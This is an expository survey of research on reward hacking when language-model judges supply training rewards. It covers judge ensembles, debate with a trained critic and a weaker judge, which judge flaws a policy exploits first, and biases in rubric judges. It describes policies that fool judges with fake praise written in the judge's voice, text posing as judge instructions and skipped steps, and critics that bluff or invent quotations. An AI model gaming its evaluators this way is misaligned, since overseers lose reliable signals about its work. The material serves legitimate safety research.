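Groups of reward models help only with errors that their members don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared groups whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with groups whose members also differed in the seed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The second kind worked better, presumably because its members had less in common. But neither kind stopped policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared.

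*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why adding judges to a group helps only up to a limit. As the group grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the average judge would produce. This matches the policy that training on true quality would give, provided the judges have no common bias. A larger group doesn't remove a common bias but reproduces it more exactly.

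Language models acting as judges probably share more errors than reward models with different seeds would suggest. The low number of effective votes among Kohli's nine judges indicates this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a group of judges to reward answers to GSM8K problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the group's score kept rising, just as it had with a single judge. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), juries also preserve the doubts their judges share, and the trained model learns to refuse to answer as a result. Checking for disagreement can't reveal an error that every judge makes, so finding it takes evidence from outside the group.

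## Experiments with a judge weaker than the trained model and an opposing critic

One possible source of outside evidence is an opponent that points out mistakes in an answer to the judge. In training by *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge too weak to assess an answer unaided can still follow an argument about it, and that true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

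Early work mostly measured whether debate helped the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two models argued for assigned answers to questions about a text. Training them to win made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. These results don't measure whether the trained model's own answers improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used a judge weaker than the trained model, first on its own and then with a critic.

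### Training on the judge's verdicts alone

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. The researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

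The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level, soon overtook the judge and peaked at 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell, although its reward kept rising. A policy can therefore become better than its judge at the task and still get worse with further training from that judge. The same policy reached 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so it still had room to improve. Kenton and colleagues report no run with random rewards, so it's unclear how much of the early gain came from the judge's verdicts.

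The policy learned several ways to win the judge's approval without being right. It wrote with unjustified authority, skipped steps, claimed that problems were flawed and, above all, added approving remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solution's steps instead of checking them. The judge was frozen, so this change must have come from the solutions it was reading.

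In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in numerical order, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy treated letter 9 as always coming first after lunch, counted 128 orders and filled the end of its solution with invented praise. The judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon.

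Tricks like these seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward came from the answer key, the policy scored much higher on training problems than on validation problems, but when it came from the judge, the difference was small. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap a lot with the answer key and only a little with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A few exploitable prompts might then be enough for a policy to learn a trick that it uses everywhere.

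### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the policy plays two roles, solver and critic, with a different prompt for each. One round works like this:

1. The solver reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three texts and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and *r* is the share of votes for the solver.
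4. The solver receives a reward of *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Both rewards update the same set of parameters, because the solver and the critic are one model.

Averaging eight votes smooths the reward but can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The training program has to compare several solutions or critiques to see which work best. For each problem, it randomly picks the role to train, solver or critic, so about half of each batch trains each role. If it picks the solver, the policy writes several solutions and one critique of each. If it picks the critic, the policy writes one solution and several critiques of it.

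Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A longer critique lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning.

Developers would discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer, so the critic doesn't have to be honest. In a blog post about the experiment, the research team compares it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. The training succeeds if the solver learns to answer correctly when facing such an opponent.

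Under one prompt, the critic had to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A second prompt, under which it had to make the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour. The reward of 1 − *r* rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution, so training overrode the instruction to be fair.

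### How much the critic helped

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic raised the peak by about two points. To put this in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the distance between the judge alone and the answer key:

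(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key. This figure depends heavily on the single run with the answer key. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the figure would be about two-thirds. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

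After the peak, accuracy declined with the judge alone but levelled off near its highest value with the critic. This difference is more useful than the two-point one because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate in the debate runs to a quarter of its value in the other runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, and the three runs without a critic didn't test this because they differed only in their random seeds. But slower learning doesn't easily explain the whole result. With the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held until the end, whereas a slowed-down copy of the other runs should have begun to decline by then.

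### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance during training with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between whether the judge accepts an answer and whether the answer is right. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, one that does no better than chance has 0, and one that tends to be wrong has a negative value.

Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. Then

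MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Like Youden's J, the MCC shows failures that accuracy does not. In the invented example below, the policy writes 100 answers at each stage, 70 of them correct.

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Youden's J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 74% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
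| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The judge has almost stopped rejecting wrong answers, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has halved. Its accuracy has fallen by only two points because most answers are right.

For accept-or-reject rewards, the MCC equals GRPO's advantage gap, J/σ, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of wrong answers. At a given accuracy, halving the MCC therefore halves how strongly training favours right answers.

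The MCC fell steadily during training with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with the critic. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a falling MCC. They hypothesize that the critic led to a higher peak because the solver could keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward, but they say they don't know the exact mechanism. They calculated the MCC over many problems at once, so it can mislead in the same way as a pooled J.

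The transcripts give some idea of how a critique can help. In one, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers would produce this value. The judge checked the claim, found it correct and rejected the solution. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

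### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve almost no problems itself and had to rely on what the solver and critic wrote. They also tried a longer debate, in which the solver replied to the critique before the judge voted.

Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the weakened judge faster than it had fooled the original one. Adding the critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding the reply slowed it further. The policy's accuracy was also higher with each addition. With both, the policy trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the original judge and a critic. The reply had made no difference with the original judge, whose performance the critic already kept stable.

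With the critic and the reply, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than that of the original judge with a critic, but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the level for maintaining accuracy, although a lower level slows learning. This agrees with the mathematical analysis of random errors, in which the sign of J matters more than its size.

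The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed, made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the reply, and the solver's first answers improved.

In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Its accuracy began much lower than with the normal prompt but rose to about the same peak, with or without a critic. The researchers think the solver could earn reward more easily by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem than by convincing the judge to accept a false solution. With the weakened judge, accuracy peaked at about the same level even when both the solver and the critic were instructed to mislead, although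 the judge did worse.

An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because training can easily teach a policy to ignore it. The research team's post warns that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Two copies of a model that already shared a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

### Critics that win by misleading the judge

The critic's reward depends on the judge's vote, so the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. The solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, all solutions earn the same reward, so the solver learns nothing.

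The word limit prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think some such restriction will usually be necessary, because critics will otherwise learn to fool the judge. The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution and can adapt to it. Even with a limit, it sometimes used bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. A limit also has a drawback, since some subtle mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

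Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which this problem got worse during training. It had a similar design, using mathematics problems, a policy of about 30 billion parameters and a weaker judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless critiques. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were easy for this policy, which solved most of them from the start, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, there was plenty of room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions.

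The two results are compatible because the two kinds of exploitation cause different errors. A solver that fools the judge gets wrong answers accepted, and training makes those answers more common, whereas a critic that fools the judge gets right answers rejected. Those rejections weaken the reward for being right but don't favour any particular wrong answer, so the solver can keep improving as long as the judge, after reading the critiques, still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. This condition no longer held in the runs with unlimited critiques.

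In another test, the researchers investigated why the critic stopped improving fairly early. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could learn to recognise right and wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

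### Alternatives to a trained critic

Kenton and colleagues tried several other arrangements, and none did better than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the solution it preferred received a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped a correct solution would help the judge recognise an incorrect one. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge rated single solutions. A comparison efficiently trains the policy to produce whatever the judge prefers, and the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

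Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, also failed. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, possibly because the solver put effort into the format instead of the problem.

Preliminary runs with a frozen critic also did no better than the judge alone, and the researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in an experiment that used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions in programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, the group used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The group imitated a trained solver by favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a trained critic by favouring the critiques that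 lowered the score most.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy on the programming questions. Adding unselected critiques corrected this, and Arcadia Alignment detected no further gain from selecting the best critiques. Replies helped on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs.

Selection may understate the need for a trained critic, because it can choose only from solutions that the original model already writes. A policy in training can gradually develop new tricks, including some that work against a frozen critic. The evidence on either side is thin, because Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with frozen critics, and Arcadia Alignment used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from better critiques.

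### When a critique improves a judge's verdict

For a critic to help in training, its critiques must first make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this step without training any model. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. The same model then acted as critic and chose whether to agree with the answer. A weaker judge, always from the same developer, read the exchange and decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

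The experiments measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer gets zero on the second score, so its macro-F1 can't be high. The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a judge, and made no difference in the other two.

Two things separated the successful pairings from the failed ones. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic. In the two failed pairings, they were almost equally good at this. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged answers from gpt-oss-120B without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the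 judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. In the successful pairings, judges checked at least 78% of the time in every condition.

Every strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help, so this difference didn't predict success. Success depended instead on the critic's advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

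Where the critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers it rejected about the same. Kenton and colleagues' policy exploited these wrong acceptances when it had no critic. Their experiment also seems to have met both conditions, since the policy could learn to classify solutions well and the original judge worked through the critiques step by step, although the weakened judge was easily swayed.

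A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and reported that the critic helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject. That count compares full debate against a proposer defending the answer at length. For training, the more relevant comparison is with a judge that reads only the answer, as in ordinary RLAIF. The table gives macro-F1 for each arrangement.

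| Subject | Strong model / judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
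| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

By this standard, the critic clearly helped in four combinations instead of five. The apparent gain for gpt-oss in mathematics arose because the proposer's long defence misled the judge, which had done just as well with the answer alone. The table also shows that exchanges after the first critique added little. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their original judge, and the solver's reply helped only after they weakened the judge.

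A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects about equally often, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses. The critic's advantage over a one-sided defence remained significant in all five cases.

More seriously, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing was mostly approving the critic's opinion. The judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is to be expected, because the critic makes more mistakes on harder questions. If the judge was mostly deferring to the critic, a developer could get similar verdicts by using the stronger model as the judge. Relying on the critic would also be risky in training, where it is rewarded for winning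 rather than for honesty.

### Cost

Training with a critic takes a lot of computation. Every solution needs a critique as well as the judge's votes, only half of each batch trains the solver, and the lower learning rate means training takes more steps to reach the peak. The solver and critic may also interfere with each other's learning because they share parameters. Kenton and colleagues note that separate models would avoid this but double the memory needed for parameters.

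Selection is an expensive substitute for deep debates because the number of texts multiplies at every turn. Arcadia Alignment's design required about 52,500 texts for each question, at a cost of around $500. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single critique is the best use of the money if the aim is only to label answers.

### Tasks without answer keys

All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, although debate is meant for tasks without them, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents.

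These results may overstate how well the method works outside mathematics. A judge can settle a dispute about a calculation by doing the calculation, as the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment often did. There may be no comparable way to settle whether an essay is insightful, so a judge could find it harder to tell sound criticism from merely forceful criticism. The policy and the judge were also closely related models, and the judge's own success rate was within about eight percentage points of the policy's best. A much weaker judge, or a human overseeing a far more capable system, might fail in ways this experiment couldn't reveal.

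The mathematics task was harder than it needed to be, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Even when the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer could still be correct by luck, so the judge might have to solve the problem to be sure. On a task where the goal is sound reasoning, the critic would only need to show the judge a specific flaw.

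Testing debate on such tasks requires another trusted measure. The research team's post suggests training with smaller models and assessing the results with a more powerful judge that is not used in the reward. A policy might still learn tricks that fool both judges, as happened in the experiment with small reasoning judges.

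## Experiments on which judge errors get exploited

A judge's error affects training only if the policy produces answers that the judge wrongly rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing the name of a certain programming language. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes wrote that name, and its accuracy was 0.6% after training with the altered checker, compared with 85.6% after training with a faultless one. A chat model of similar size never wrote the name during training, so it learned about as well as it would have without the flaw.

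### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines the two conditions in a single number, a flawed pattern's *exposure*. This is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards for that pattern per step.

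Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. It produces a common pattern 2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. It produces a rarer pattern 1% of the time, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

- common pattern: 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step
- rare pattern: 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 rewards per step

The rare pattern fools the judge more reliably, but the policy will probably exploit the common one first because it collects rewards faster.

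Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The judges' task was easy because they were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's. The researchers studied 14 patterns already known to fool such judges, including meaningless symbols, bare claims that the answer is correct, text written to look like an instruction to the judge, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them.

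Only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the patterns. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They made three starting policies and rotated the amounts, so a pattern common in one was rare in another, while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

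They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of all test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge was up by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

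| Measure | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with only two planted patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The researchers designed the ten extra runs so that exposure would disagree with at least one of the simpler measures, and recorded their predictions in advance. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate.

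The false-positive rate is still useful on its own. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated the patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Testing only the judge therefore reveals most of the dangerous patterns, but it is a much less reliable way to predict which one the policy will find first.

Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the wait before exploitation began. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted would put the start at about step 89 for the common pattern in the example and step 119 for the rare one, though either estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of nearly two. The formula probably applies only to their training settings. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting policy could begin reward hacking at very different times when the researchers changed the learning rate,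 the number of answers sampled or the order of the training problems.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original model solved it in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it in five to seven. They trained 12 matched pairs of runs, with one run in each pair on the hard problems and the other on the easy ones. In seven of the runs on hard problems, the policy exploited a flaw. It never did so on the easy problems, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4 rewards per step.

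The explanation lies in GRPO's advantages. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version used in the earlier examples. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

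Training also makes a trick less likely each time the judge rejects it. As in the analysis of random errors, the trick's average advantage is about (FPR − *q*)/σ, so it becomes more common overall only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. For the common pattern in the example, the advantage is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4 = +1.0 on hard problems with *q* = 0.2, and (0.6 − 0.64)/0.48 = −0.08 on easy problems with *q* = 0.64. An honest attempt at an easy problem gets a higher average reward than the trick, so training discourages the trick there.

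By the same calculation, the two patterns are closer than their exposure suggests. The rare pattern's average advantage on hard problems is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.75. Multiplying each pattern's average advantage by its production rate gives 0.020 for the common pattern and 0.0175 for the rare one, so the common pattern's lead shrinks from a third to a seventh. Lyu and colleagues found that this refined score gave the same winners as exposure in the main runs and better separated exploited patterns from the rest.

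*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* reports a result that fits this explanation. When the altered checker rewarded the programming-language word only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it. Honest answers presumably soon earned more reward, since the policy could learn to solve about 90% of the problems.

The judges' acceptance rates on hard and easy problems differed almost as much within a single collection, so the fact that the problems came partly from different collections probably explains little of the difference. Avoiding hard problems would be an unattractive safeguard, because a policy has the most to learn from them.

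### Why the policy exploited a more accurate judge

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge maths answers better. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained with it learned to exploit its errors, which did not happen with the original judge. The best average score over six maths benchmarks was 55.6 for the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge and 57.3 for the one trained with the original.

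Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on 1,000 of their policy's ordinary answers, half right and half wrong. The fine-tuned judge's accuracy was 0.979 and the original's was 0.933, which correspond to Youden's J values of about 0.96 and 0.87. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in only one.

The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. The accuracy test used ordinary attempts at the problems, so it contained almost no examples of the patterns that the policy later exploited.

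Larger judges weren't always safer either. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, accepted one answer made only of symbols on about 85% of problems. The smallest, with half a billion, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. That judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues also found judges of this kind harder to fool.

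### Patches and later exploits

A developer who can predict the first exploit can block it, but the policy may then find another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a program to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Fine-tuning the judge to reject known tricks may work better. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the unmodified judges. However, a new search found other short texts that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

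Exposure predicts only the first exploit because, as that exploit spreads, it changes the average that the policy's answers are compared with. Once the common pattern in the example fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own 60%, so the pattern no longer beats the average. The rare pattern, accepted 90% of the time, still does and can take over if the policy still produces it. In three of the four runs where Lyu and colleagues planted such a pair, the pattern that fooled the judge more reliably began to spread rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other, and had replaced it by step 300.

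The main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. In three control runs without planting, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Its natural exposure was below 0.03 rewards per step, and no pattern in the main runs spread with an exposure below 1.92. The experiment therefore tests which available flaw a policy will exploit, not how often policies discover flaws unaided. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, after the policy found a flaw itself.

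Such an audit also covers only the patterns someone thinks to test. Lyu and colleagues used one small policy and 14 known patterns, and a more capable policy might find others. Their sample of 4,000 answers is enough to find any pattern common enough to spread early in training, but errors on rarer answers are harmless at first and can become important in a longer run.

Exposure can also overstate the danger of an error that works on only one problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the reward came from unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every program that passed was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong code in those groups. But Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer and that wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes the tests for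 one problem probably doesn't help with the next, whereas a false claim of correctness can work on any problem.

### Biases added to a rubric judge

Judges of open-ended answers have subtler weaknesses: they tend to favour long answers, answers that praise themselves, and particular formats, tones or wording. A real judge may have several of these biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding one known bias at a time in a test environment called CHERRL.

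One judge scored each answer against a rubric to produce a clean score. A second judge checked only whether the answer had a chosen feature, such as a sentence praising the answer itself. If the answer had the feature, the reward was the clean score plus 0.5. Both judges were copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, much larger than the policy, Qwen3-4B. The clean score served as the trusted measure. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

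The researchers tested four biases on two tasks, answering medical questions and following instructions. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its clean score stalled or fell while the reward kept rising. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. The table reports results on HealthBench for the medical task and IFBench for instruction following.

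| Task | Reward | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Before training | – | – | 42.8 |
| Medical | Clean judge | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Tone bias | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Wording bias | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise bias | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Before training | – | – | 31.7 |
| Instructions | Clean judge | – | – | 33.3 |
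| Instructions | Wording bias | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format bias | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise bias | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The policy did not exploit the judge's format bias on medical questions or its tone bias on instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the policy rarely wrote answers with those features.

The odds ratio measures how strongly a biased feature is associated with real success early in training. Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, their odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53, so self-praise is more typical of failure. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio above 1 would mean the feature is more typical of success.

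Wang and colleagues found that biases with lower odds ratios generally took longer to exploit. Their explanation is that as the policy learns to write good answers, features common in those answers become more frequent, even before the bonus has much effect. The same learning discourages features typical of bad answers, which slows their spread.

Six settings are not much evidence, and a further test weakens the case for the pattern. The researchers repeated two settings, format bias on instructions and wording bias on medical questions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both new bonuses, the policy exploited the wording bias much sooner even though it had the lower odds ratio, although the researchers conclude that the relationship held at every bonus size. The size of the bonus had a clearer effect. When it was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, exploitation of the wording bias began at step 70 instead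 of step 133.

Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold on both tasks, and it left the policy with the lowest benchmark scores, well below where it started. On medical questions, the tone and wording biases prevented most of the improvement the policy would have made under an unbiased judge, but did not push it below its starting score.

*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* similarly found that the harm a feature does depends on how it is linked to success. The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases, training models with checkers that accepted any answer containing the chosen phrase. Accuracy usually levelled off early when the phrase was common in right answers, but it collapsed when the phrase was common but typical of wrong answers. Rarer phrases typical of wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Self-praise in CHERRL did not disappear, perhaps because the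 bonus was added to the clean score, so the policy could still gain from it after its real progress had slowed.

### Errors that real rubric judges make

Errors that nobody planted can also grow during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' verdicts but did not affect the reward.

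Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the rubric criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit were judged unmet by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training.

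The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer implied but did not state, or accepted something that was on the right topic but didn't match the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. Ordinary answers can trigger all three kinds of mistake, so the policy didn't have to produce anything as strange as the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

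A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were also biased. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something in the answer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The policy's answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained one on 78.4%.

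### Detecting exploitation from training logs

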